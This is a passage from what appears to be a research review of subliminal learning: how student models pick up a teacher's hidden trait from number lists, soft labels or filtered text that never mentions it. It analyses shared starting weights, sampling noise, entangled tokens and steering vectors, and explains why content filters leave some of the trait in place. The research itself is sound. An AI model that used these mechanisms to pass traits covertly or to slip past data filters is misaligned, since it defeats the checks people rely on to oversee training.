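Once the student moves away from θ₀, the derivation no longer applies exactly. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the student through full training runs. At each step, they compared the gradient of the auxiliary loss with the gradient that would improve the student's answers on real digits. They did this for 100 random starts, each shared by a teacher and a student.

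The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but its mean was only 0.0075. Two random directions in a network of this size (about 270,000 weights) would typically have a cosine of around 0.002, positive or negative. The slight bias over many steps was enough to bring average accuracy to 55.28%, although individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora then removed the bias. Whenever the two gradients overlapped positively, they subtracted the part of the auxiliary gradient that pointed towards better digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.14%. This drop was nearly guaranteed, because the procedure cancels the first-order improvement on digits at every step. The more informative result is that the student still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before, so the distillation did not need the part of the update that taught it digits.

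A milder intervention had little effect on final accuracy. Kitkana and Arora added a penalty that kept the student's auxiliary outputs close to their starting values. They held the penalty constant for the first epoch (one pass through the data) and then reduced it to zero. The student learned digits more slowly at first but still reached 48.97% accuracy.

To explain why the bias persists, Li and colleagues split the change in the student's digit outputs into three terms. The first keeps the non-negative form of the one-step result, the second comes from the drift of the weights, and the third comes from the teacher's training on other pictures. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out. Their measurements fit this account, but they assume the averaging and don't prove it.

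### When the teacher moves too far

The derivation also assumes that D is small, but a fully trained teacher may have moved far from its starting point. Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher at different learning rates. The table gives percent accuracy on real digits.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5 | 43.2 |
| 0.0001 | 91.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.0003 | 94.3 | 54.3 |
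| 0.001 | 96.2 | 49.9 |
| 0.003 | 96.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.03 | 56.1 | 10.1 |

The teacher trained at a learning rate of 0.01 classified digits as well as the one trained at 0.0003, but its student learned nothing. Its auxiliary outputs still carried about 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 at the lower rate, a difference well within the error of the estimate. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the information remained but the student could no longer use it, because the teacher had drifted too far from the starting point it shared with the student.

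Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves open exactly what stops the transfer. They measured how similar the teacher's and student's hidden activations were, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. When they gradually separated the two models' starting weights, similarity and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy was halfway through its fall at a similarity of about 0.85, and transfer stopped completely only below about 0.70. In the learning-rate experiment, however, accuracy had already dropped to chance when similarity was still 0.89, so similar hidden activations are evidently not enough for transfer.

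The linear approximation also doesn't seem to fail abruptly. Madl compared the student's actual first step with FD and found that the cosine between them fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher's displacement grew. A more likely cause is the layer that turns hidden activations into digits. The student's digit-output weights keep their starting values because nothing trains them, while the teacher's change during its own training. Even at a learning rate of 0.0001, the teacher's digit-output weights moved by 36% of their original size. If they move much further, a student that has copied the teacher's hidden layers will convert their activations into the wrong digits.

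### Which of the shared weights matter

Chauhan and Shah froze parts of the student to find out where the learning takes place. These runs used other random starts, and the unfrozen student averaged 42.3% accuracy. Freezing the input layer, which connects the pixels to the first hidden layer, reduced accuracy to 15.2%. Freezing the output layer reduced it only to 38.2%, a drop within the variation between runs.

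The student's output layer needs to match the teacher's, but it doesn't need to be trained. In another set of runs, with a baseline accuracy of 64.3%, giving the student new random weights for the whole output layer reduced accuracy to 9.3%. Replacing only the weights of the three auxiliary outputs reduced accuracy to 38.0%.

They also trained students on the averaged auxiliary outputs of several teachers, only one of which shared the student's start. Accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five, although the averaged outputs held just as much information about the digits by the same estimate as before. In ordinary distillation, a group of independently trained networks makes a good teacher because the output for "7" means the same thing in every network. The meaning of an auxiliary output differs between networks because it depends on each network's random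 weights.

When Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of the student digit classifier, the constants added to each unit's input, its accuracy stayed near chance. They explain the number-sequence result by a steering vector, which is also a constant added to a model's activations, so their explanation does not apply to the digit classifier. The digit student has to change how its hidden layers respond to different inputs.

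Brockers and colleagues took the question further by replacing the student's starting weights one layer at a time. Their findings qualify the claim that the whole start must be shared:

- New random weights in either hidden layer, or in both, weakened transfer. It recovered when there were enough auxiliary outputs.
- New weights for the auxiliary outputs disrupted transfer severely.
- New weights for the digit outputs kept the student at chance, however many auxiliary outputs it matched.

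Transfer also worked between different architectures, as long as the teacher and student had the same output weights. It still occurred with one hidden layer more or fewer, or with a convolutional network, a type designed for images, as the student. But a student that was too narrow could not match the teacher's auxiliary outputs, and one that was too wide overfitted the noise.

The network with one hidden unit behaves the same way. If the output weights stay at 3 and 2, the student's w can start at −4 instead of 1, and matching the auxiliary output still brings it to 1.5. The first-order argument no longer guarantees anything here, because J′ and J differ. With enough auxiliary outputs, the student can instead learn the teacher's last hidden layer as a function of the input, much as the student networks of Nayak and colleagues learned the class outputs. The shared digit weights then turn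 that hidden layer into answers.

A fully shared starting point isn't always enough. When Brockers and colleagues widened the hidden layers of teacher and student together, the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed, while the teacher stayed accurate. The student's accuracy collapsed mainly because its auxiliary-output weights drifted away from the teacher's during training. When the experimenters held those weights fixed, accuracy fell much more slowly.

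### Arbitrary connections in language models

If the link between digits and auxiliary outputs depends on arbitrary details of the starting weights, the link between cats and numbers might too. Hadley and Gultepe tested this in two language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added random noise to a model's weights before the experiment and used the same noisy copy as the base for both teacher and student.

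The experiment separates two explanations of the number-sequence result. If the numbers reflect something the model has learned about cats, such as their nine lives, noise should damage that association and reduce transfer. If the prompt about cats instead shifts the numbers through accidental, meaningless connections, noise should increase transfer, because it adds more such connections and the teacher and student share them.

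With noise added to the weights, transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds. The standard deviation of the noise was 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama, about as much as the models could take and still follow instructions. The noise alone barely changed their animal preferences.

Hadley and Gultepe think a shared start matters because the student can link a shift in the numbers to cats only if it has the same accidental connections as the teacher. They do not claim that such connections are the only way a trait can transfer. Their main comparison also doesn't show what would happen if the teacher and student had different noise, which would test the role of the starting point more directly.

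### Why older students could start anywhere

The digit experiment is a case of data-free distillation. Its inputs are random noise, its training targets are soft labels over the three auxiliary outputs, and it involves no sampled tokens. Students with an entirely different starting point still fail to acquire the trait. The need for a shared starting point therefore cannot come from sampling tokens, which is one of the most visible differences between the number-sequence experiment and the older work.

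The need for a shared start comes from testing the student on outputs that were not in its loss. Nayak and colleagues' students were trained to match the teacher's ten class outputs on noise, then tested on the same ten outputs. Whatever weights such a student begins with, training adjusts its hidden layers and class outputs together until they produce the teacher's answers. In the one-unit example, this would mean training the digit output directly towards 4.5, which the student could reach from any start by changing w, the output weight or both. When a student matches only auxiliary outputs, training doesn't adjust its digit outputs to fit the hidden layer. They work only if their weights already suit the hidden layer the student is learning, and in these experiments they did because the student and teacher started from the same weights.

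| | Outputs in the student's loss | Outputs tested | Shared weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues' noise experiment | Ten class outputs | The same ten | None |
| Auxiliary-output experiment | Three or more auxiliary outputs | Ten digit outputs | The output weights at least; the whole start when there are few auxiliary outputs |

This also helps explain why Stanton and colleagues found that giving students their teacher's initial weights had no measurable effect on fidelity. They measured agreement on the class outputs that the students had trained on, where a shared starting point adds little.

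Language models separate their outputs less clearly, because the same output layer produces both number tokens and animal names, which compete in the same softmax. Brockers and colleagues suggest treating the number tokens as the auxiliary outputs and the animal names as the digit outputs, but they have not tested this. If they are right, two language models would need compatible output layers for a trait to pass between them, but might not need the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between language models with different initial weights.

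## How much less does a sampled token tell the student than full logits?

Suppose a model continues a certain list of numbers with 482 with probability 0.10, and a prompt about loving owls raises this to 0.12. A soft label contains the new probability, so a student trained on soft labels gets the whole shift from one example. A sampled token shows only which number came up on one occasion. Anyone estimating the probability from such tokens would have to draw many of them and count the 482s. The standard error of the estimate, the typical size of its chance error, is

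SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

for n draws of a number with probability p. With p = 0.10, the shift of 0.02 equals two standard errors after 900 draws, which is roughly where it starts to stand out from chance. Rarer numbers need far more. If the trait raises a number's probability from 0.001 to 0.0012, also an increase of a fifth, the same test takes about 100,000 draws.

The calculation assumes that the teacher samples at random. If it always gave its top choice, 482 might never appear, and more data would not help. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a 2025 research post by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, relates this to work by Behrens and Zdeborová, whose students recovered randomly assigned class labels from a teacher's soft labels. The students could also have recovered them from a large number of random draws, but not from the teacher's top choices alone.

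Most lists in the number-sequence experiment occur only once in the training data, and none appears with 900 continuations. The student has to combine evidence from thousands of different lists, which works only if one change to its weights can account for small shifts in token probabilities across many of them.

If the teacher gives 482 a probability of 0.12 and the student gives it 0.10, a soft label raises the student's logit for 482 in proportion to the difference, 0.02. On the same scale, a sampled token raises the logit by 0.90 if the token is 482 and lowers it by 0.10 otherwise. The average change is 0.12 × 0.90 − 0.88 × 0.10, which is also 0.02. A sampled label therefore gives the same gradient as the soft label on average, but adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 16 times the signal.

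### Recovering a known trait from noisy labels

Published demonstrations of trait transfer usually use tens of thousands of examples. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, consider two possible reasons. A small set of number sequences might not contain enough information to identify the trait, or sampling noise might hide the information it does contain. Soft labels on a small set should work well only in the second case.

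Chen and colleagues tested this with a trait they knew exactly, a steering vector trained on 50 questions and answers to make a model name a chosen animal. They kept the vector short so that its effects stayed roughly linear. The teacher was the model with this vector added in all but the first two and last two layers, and it wrote number sequences as usual. The student was a frozen copy of the same model with its own vector, which started at zero and was the only part trained. They measured transfer as the cosine between the two vectors. They did this for five animals in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained students on the same sequences with either the sampled tokens or the teacher's full distributions as labels.

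Let D be the teacher's vector, which plays the part of the teacher's displacement in the first-order argument. The student's first step is then proportional to

- F D with soft labels
- F D − ξ with sampled labels, where ξ has mean zero and covariance of about F / N

N is the number of sampled tokens. F is still the average of JᵀHJ, but J now has one column for each component of the vector instead of one for each weight.

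With enough tokens, ξ is small and the two first steps are nearly the same. Chen and colleagues found that the cosine between them was close to 1. But neither step was closely aligned with D, because F multiplies each part of D by a factor λ, which is large for parts that strongly affect the number probabilities and small for parts that barely affect them. More data gives a better estimate of FD, but it doesn't bring the direction of FD closer to that of D.

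Further training steps gradually undo the distortion. With learning rate η, the share of a component that the student has recovered after k steps is

share = 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

The student therefore learns steep directions first and flat ones much later. Sampled labels add noise to each component with a standard deviation of share / √(Nλ), so the noise ends up largest in the flattest directions. The invented example below uses η = 0.5 and a teacher component of size 1 in both directions.

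| | Steep direction, λ = 1 | Flat direction, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share recovered after 1 step | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Share recovered after 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Share recovered after 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Noise after 1,000 steps, 100 sampled tokens | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Noise after 1,000 steps, 10,000 sampled tokens | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A student with soft labels can keep training. With 100 sampled tokens, the noise in the flat direction eventually becomes as large as the signal, so the student does better to stop early. Its expected squared error in that direction is smallest after about 138 steps, when it has recovered half the component. With 10,000 tokens, the error is smallest after about 921 steps, when the student has recovered 99% of the component.

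The experiments show the same pattern. Soft labels on a few hundred sequences were enough for the student to recover almost all of the teacher's vector. After 10,000 steps of a longer run with 500 Qwen sequences, the student had recovered 99% of the vector in the steepest group of directions and 77% in the flattest. Recovery from sampled tokens levelled off well below this, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

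Chen and colleagues tracked the error of students trained on sampled tokens for the cat trait in Qwen, using a scale where an untrained student scores 1. With 500 sequences, the error fell for 100 updates and then rose to 2.756 by update 1,000, leaving the student further from the teacher's vector than when it started. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates.

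Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding prompts. Training repeatedly on the old answers is no substitute, because their chance errors stay the same.

Chen and colleagues also corrected the first step by multiplying it by an approximate inverse of F. The corrected step was much closer to D for all five animals, which is good evidence that F causes the distortion. They used the teacher's vector to tune the correction, so this method can't find an unknown trait. Recovery was generally worse in Gemma, where more of the teacher's vector lay in flat directions.

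These results concern a student that can learn only one vector inside the teacher's own model. A LoRA student has many more ways to fit the numbers. There is still reason to study the simpler setting, because Blank and colleagues found that a vector approximates the effect of a prompt about an animal fairly well, and that LoRA students acquire a similar vector. Chen and colleagues leave open whether sampling noise also explains the data requirements of prompted teachers and LoRA students, whose changes may be larger and less linear.

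### Entangled tokens

Sampling can reveal a trait only if the trait changes the probabilities of the numbers. Zur and colleagues proposed that this happens through entangled tokens, pairs such as "owl" and "087" whose probabilities rise together.

A language model computes a token's logit by comparing its last hidden activation with an output vector for that token. The model has tens of thousands of tokens, but their vectors have only a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. An activation that favours "owl" therefore also slightly favours any number whose vector points in a similar direction. On this account, a teacher that prefers owls writes those numbers a little more often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to say "owl".

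To find such numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the most probable number among the unlikely answers, which was 087. When they then told the model that it loved 087, the probability of "owl" rose from 1%, making it one of the five most probable answers. Telling the model that it loved 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

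For most animals in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's number dataset than in the others. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for fine-tuning on numbers. Both methods worked for bear, cat, and penguin, and both failed for bull, dog, and lion.

Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from sampling any token with a probability below 5%. In GPT-4.1 nano, this cut the transfer of the owl preference from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens evidently contribute to transfer, but much of it occurs without them. Nief and colleagues report that the teacher's sampling temperature can also materially affect transfer.

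According to Blank and colleagues, a follow-up study by Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transfer when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled with the animal. This finding counts directly against entanglement as the general explanation.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, gives a further reason for doubt. For 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in Llama 3.1, Velmurugan compared the similarity of the animal and number output vectors with the effect of each number prompt on each animal. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, the link between number and animal disappeared once the score covered every digit. Velmurugan tested only prompts on models with fixed weights, so the results do not directly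 concern fine-tuning. Together with the findings of Schrodi and colleagues, they suggest that entanglement is at most one of several routes.

### A few tokens carry most of the signal

Schrodi and colleagues instead proposed divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) restates their finding that traits still transfer if the loss covers only these positions, and that transfer weakens if the loss leaves them out.

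Positions where the top choice changes are likely to be rare, because a small shift in probability changes it only where two tokens were almost equally likely. *Imprinting* (2026) used text answers from two Qwen3-32B teachers with opposite attitudes to harm, and found that such positions made up about 2% of the total.

Liu and colleagues measure the same unevenness without relying on top choices. For each token in a number sequence, they calculate a preference gap:

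gap = log P(token | prompt with the trait) − average of log P(token | comparison prompts)

In the opening example, the gap is log(0.12 / 0.10), or 0.18, if the teacher draws 482, and about −0.02 if it draws another number. The average over the teacher's draws is only 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that this average is never negative when the teacher samples with the trait prompt, because it equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

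In sequences from an owl-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher, the five tokens with the largest absolute gaps accounted for 67% of the total absolute gap. For a teacher with a malicious prompt, the figure was 71%. The second teacher's lists averaged roughly 39 tokens, so five is about an eighth of a list. The gaps are concentrated, but less than these figures suggest, because the largest five of 39 would account for about 30% even if the gaps followed a normal distribution around zero.

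Chance variation in the sampled numbers can produce a preference that the teacher's prompt did not mention. Liu and colleagues took number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher and sorted them by how much better they fit a prompt about owls than prompts about other animals. They divided the lists into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each. The students trained on the two most owl-like groups named owls in 15.7% and 16.3% of their answers. The other four did so in less than 1%, and the untrained model in 1.1%. Each group had only one run, but the difference is large.

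### Frequencies or sequences?

A trait might make certain numbers more common everywhere, in which case a student could learn it from their overall frequencies. Or it might make 482 more likely only after certain prompts or certain other numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the first possibility in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models without chat training and made teachers by fine-tuning instead of prompting. Their test had three steps:

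1. Count how often each number comes first in 10,000 lists written by a teacher with the trait.
2. Take lists written by the untuned base model and replace every number with an independent random draw from those counts.
3. Train a student on the synthetic lists and compare it with a student trained on the teacher's own lists.

The synthetic lists kept the teacher's number frequencies but lost any connection with the prompt or the preceding numbers. Across three versions of Pythia-160M and four animals, they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. With the dog preference in the standard Pythia-160M, for instance, students gave "dog" an average probability of 73.0% after training on the teacher's lists, 45.9% after training on the synthetic ones and 1.1% in the control condition, so the synthetic lists kept 62% of the transfer. In four OLMo-1B models with a preference for elephants,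 they kept only 5% to 36%.

It mattered which numbers were common. Tang and colleagues also swapped frequencies among numbers of the same length, so some numbers were still much more common than others, but they were no longer the ones the teacher favoured. Transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

The Pythia result contradicts earlier findings, which Tang and colleagues restate. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same in Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling keeps every number but destroys the numbers' order and their link to the prompt, and it sharply reduced transfer in all these models. Both groups concluded that the signal lay mainly in the sequences.

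Part of the disagreement probably comes from the length of the lists. The Pythia teachers in the main test had learned to stop early and wrote an average of 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list, while the synthetic lists had about ten, so students trained on the synthetic lists saw far more draws. When Tang and colleagues cut these lists to one number, the share of the dog preference that remained fell from 62% to 29%. A list of one number also has no order to destroy, so the test removed little except the link with the prompt. Twelve other teachers wrote longer lists, and the synthetic versions of those lists kept an average of 11% of the preference, which is closer to the shuffling results.

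List length does not explain the low figures in OLMo, because the strong teachers there also wrote mostly single numbers. The safest reading is that frequencies can be enough in some models but most of the signal in larger chat models depends on context.

This affects how much data a student needs. A change in overall frequency shows up in every list, so the student can use all the draws to estimate it, as in the 900-draw calculation. If the change depends on context, each context may contribute only one draw, and the student has to find what the contexts have in common.

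### Sampled tokens and soft labels in LoRA students

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label in LoRA students, which can learn more than one vector. One teacher, based on Qwen3.5-9B, answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and it then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on soft labels for 90,000 of these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others.

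A student trained on sampled tokens learned the same rule from 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end. This was a single student with a different teacher, so the factor of 50 is only a rough guide to how much more data a student needs when it learns from sampled tokens.

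In a harder test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. Its students trained on 260,000 filtered texts that contained no digits or words from the task. Dubiński and colleagues gave one student the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, leaving out any that the filter would have removed. This student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, while those of a student trained on the sampled tokens explained none. The sampled tokens did teach the second student to answer with four numbers, which the untuned model almost never did.

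Besides being less noisy, soft labels may include the teacher's probability for the animal's name, even at positions where the text contains nothing about animals. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on the teacher's full distribution for ordinary text. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave. In a related test with a preference for bears, they limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and then removed animal names. Transfer dropped sharply, although some remained when teacher and student shared a base model.

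When the animal's name is in the loss, the student trains directly on the output the experimenters later test, much as Nayak and colleagues' students did. Chen and colleagues' soft labels also covered the whole vocabulary, so some of their advantage may have come from the word "cat" itself. This can't be the general explanation, because the soft labels in the French experiment covered only the 29 tokens that can occur in a valid list of numbers, and the rule still transferred.

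Transfer through sampled tokens therefore takes more examples and is less accurate, but it is still possible. One student learned nothing about the random network, but that doesn't rule out learning it from sampled tokens, because the French student also seemed to have learned nothing for its first 3.4 million examples.

Krishna and colleagues' BERT copies learned almost as well from hard labels (the teacher's top choices) as from probabilities, because they had to copy the teacher's choice between a few classes and each label gave them that choice directly. A preference for owls only slightly changes which number comes next, so most of what a sampled number shows has nothing to do with owls, and sampling loses much more of the information the student needs.

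## Is acquiring one disposition the same as copying a whole function?

Nayak and colleagues' student models had to learn to classify images from scratch. A student in the number-sequence experiment starts as a copy of a finished chat model, which can already continue a list of numbers, name a favourite animal and write a page about owls. It only has to acquire a stronger tendency to name owls.

The two designs also differ in whether the training signal includes the outputs that the experimenters later test. This difference is easy to confuse with how much the student has to learn, because a student that picks up a trait from data that never mentions it can seem to have learned a great deal.

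### How much the student has to learn

A classifier with random weights scores at chance on every class and can learn the boundaries between classes only from the teacher's outputs. This is why class balance mattered so much in the older experiments.

The number-trained student needs far less. In one experiment, Blank and colleagues instructed the teacher to act as a pirate while it wrote lists of numbers. When asked to describe its typical day, the student trained on those lists replied, "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing. Ahoy!" The base model replied, "Answering questions, learning, updating knowledge." Lists of numbers cannot have taught the student how pirates talk. The base model had learned that in pretraining, and training on the numbers only made the student talk that way without being told to.

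Blank and colleagues then measured what the training changed inside the model. A language model keeps a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. They recorded it at the point where the model is about to answer a request x for more numbers, and computed two average differences:

v_teacher = average of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

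v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h is the residual stream at one layer. The first vector is the average effect of the prompt about cats, and the second is the average effect of training on the numbers. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's shift became closely aligned with v_teacher. In control students, the cosine similarity stayed around 0.1.

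Alignment alone could be a side effect of training, so Blank and colleagues also added and removed the vectors:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the teacher's prompt, but remove v_teacher while it writes the numbers | Its students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Drop the prompt and add v_teacher instead | Its students name the animal significantly more often than the base model |
| Add v_student to the base model, with no training | The base model expresses the trait significantly more often |
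| Reset the student's activations along v_student to the base model's values | More than half of the trait disappears |

The same pattern appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or paraphrases instead of numbers. It also mostly held when the teacher had acquired its trait through fine-tuning. The vector is only part of the explanation. In Qwen, adding v_student did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate the preference.

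Even so, the change is small. A vector of this kind has a few thousand components, whereas the model has about seven billion weights.

Hadley and Gultepe report a different result for prompted teachers. In their experiments, students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. Vectors trained directly on a prompted teacher's numbers also failed to transfer the trait. Their comparison vector may explain part of the disagreement, because they built it from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the prompt's effect on number writing. But this would not explain why their trained vectors failed.

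### Which traits transfer

If the student acquires a vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can change the model's answers. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. They added each animal's v_teacher to the base model, counted how often the model named that animal, and compared the counts with the results of ordinary number training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never produced the animal's name, and number training did not transfer the preference either. The peacock vector worked well, but the peacock student showed no preference after two epochs of training. After ten, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

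The correlation is weaker evidence for the vector account than it looks. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang et al.) found a similar association among Pythia teachers fine-tuned with different settings, but it was no longer detectable after controlling for how strongly each teacher preferred the animal. A teacher with a weak preference may have both a weak vector and little to transfer. The interventions in the table are better evidence because they change the vector directly.

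Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors that had no recognisable meaning. The students still acquired these vectors. Their activations shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, and they became better at predicting the teacher's number lists. Their answers to ordinary questions showed no trait, because the vectors did not correspond to one. So even when a trait fails to transfer, the student may have copied something from the teacher that questions about animals would not reveal.

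### How specific is the acquired trait?

A direction that makes a model more likely to say "emerald" may also make it more likely to say "green". Most experiments would miss this because they count only the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, instead scored 30 possible answers for every student. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they computed

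gain(z, z′) = average over questions of log [P_after(z′) / P_before(z′)]

where P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the answer before and after the student's training. They repeated this under 30 conditions, which covered colours, cities and animals, five models, and several kinds of carrier data, including numbers, chemical symbols and Python code.

With 30 teachers in each condition, the teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of 900 cases. Each trait had 29 competitors, so a random order would put it first in 3.3% of cases. Some other answer gained more in the remaining 75.3%. In 56.4% of all cases, an answer from the same group gained more than the teacher's own trait, such as another shade of red for a red-loving teacher.

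One teacher was instructed to love vermilion. Compared with a control student, its student's natural log-probability rose on average by 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion. This means the probability of red rose by an average factor of about 54,000 and scarlet by about 500, while vermilion rose by less than a fifth. An experimenter who counted only "vermilion" would have concluded that almost nothing had transferred.

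The broad part of the change came first. Before training, Qwen gave blue 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours. By step 43, blue had become less likely in the students of 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours had become more likely, whatever colour the teacher preferred. Zhao and Zhong used the effective rank of the table of gains, roughly the number of distinct patterns in it, to measure how much the students' changes varied. The effective rank was 1.09 at step 43, so nearly all students had changed in the same way, and it rose to 4.74 by step 471. Most of what a student learns early therefore comes from number training in general, which is another reason to include a control student.

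The vector account predicts much of this pattern. Zhao and Zhong added each prompt's vector to the untrained student and recorded which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings in Qwen2.5, these changes correlated with the gains from actual training at 0.35 to 0.81. Three measures based on entangled tokens did much worse.

They also gave teachers two favourite colours at once. When the vectors for the two colours pointed in opposing directions, the student favoured one colour more than the control student did and the other less in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the vectors were aligned. This trade-off would be expected if both colours act through a single shift in activations, because one shift cannot point in opposing directions.

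Zhao and Zhong found that traits with similar effects on the number probabilities tended to transfer to each other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. The connection between traits and numbers evidently preserves some of the similarity between traits, though the numbers may mean nothing in themselves. This also counts against part of Hadley and Gultepe's view. They argue that if the connections are accidental, prompts about similar animals, such as lions and tigers, need not produce similar lists.

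The acquired preference is also narrower in the prompts it affects. Tang and colleagues found that their students became much more likely to name the target animal when a sentence called for a favourite, but changed far less on arithmetic and general knowledge, where an animal would be out of place. Blank and colleagues note that a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, so it acquires something closer to a preference than to a habit of saying "cat".

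A classifier's test set covers every class it has learned, so a student that mislabeled every object in one class would lose accuracy. The usual score in the number-sequence experiment covers only one answer. The student could change a lot without affecting that score, so it is weak evidence of how much of the teacher the student has copied.

### Was the tested behaviour in the training signal?

A behaviour can be absent from a student's training because the inputs contain no examples of it, or because the loss leaves out the outputs that express it. The older experiments usually lacked only the examples.

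| Experiment | Behaviour tested | Examples in the training data | Teacher's probability for the tested output in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues' noise experiment | Classifying real images | None | Yes |
| Hinton and colleagues' missing digit | Recognising a 3 | None | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues, ten most likely tokens | Naming the bear | Screened out | Yes, wherever "bear" is among the ten |
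| Tang and colleagues, animal names removed | Naming the bear | Screened out | No, but related words may remain |
| Madl's masked name | Naming a brand | None | No, but neighbouring tokens remain |
| Number sequences with sampled tokens | Naming an animal | Filtered out | No |

The missing-digit experiment is the part of the original distillation paper closest to the newer result. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the MNIST transfer set and distilled a student on the other nine digits. The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of the threes without having trained on one.

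Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, the constant it adds to the logit for 3 on every picture, was much too low. This is unsurprising, because the teacher would rarely have given 3 a high probability on a set without any threes. When Hinton and colleagues raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so it recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the value 3.5 using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But changing one constant can't teach a network what a 3 looks like, so the student must have learned that before the bias was raised.

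The student had learned what a 3 looks like from other digits, because the soft label for each image also adjusts the logit for 3. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 the probabilities are reversed. From thousands of such differences, the student learns which strokes belong to a 3. Even a student trained on a transfer set with only 7s and 8s learned a good deal about the other eight digits. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but only 13.2% after a correction to its biases for 7 and 8.

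The experiment shows that a student can learn to recognise something it has never seen. It does not show that a student can learn an output missing from its loss, as the digit student with auxiliary outputs had to do.

### Why filtering the text leaves the soft labels intact

The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose a training text contains "The hikers reached a cabin", and a bear-loving teacher assigns probabilities to the next word at each position. After "a", the teacher gives "cabin" a probability of 0.05 and "bear" 0.03, while the student gives "bear" only 0.005. A filter that removes text mentioning bears would keep this sentence. But training on the soft label would still raise the student's logit for "bear", in proportion to the 0.025 difference between the two models' probabilities.

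If the teacher wrote the text and the student trained only on sampled tokens, the filter would have a much larger effect. The teacher would write "bear" at this point in about three texts out of a hundred, and the filter would delete those three. In the remaining texts, "bear" is never the target here, so the loss can only lower its logit, however much the teacher prefers bears. So for the words the filter removes, sampled tokens no longer give the same average gradient as soft labels.

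Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia-160M teacher on synthetic documents that presented the bear as people's favourite animal. The student then continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. They screened the prompts and continuations for bears and associated words, and limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens. The word "bear" was not among the 20 most frequent tokens in these top tens, but words related to bears appeared there more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model's top tens.

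They then removed animal names from the loss. They listed the singular and plural forms of ten animals, with and without a capital letter and a leading space, and kept the 43 spellings that the model treats as single tokens. They took these tokens out of both models' distributions before calculating the loss, so the student's logits for them received no gradient.

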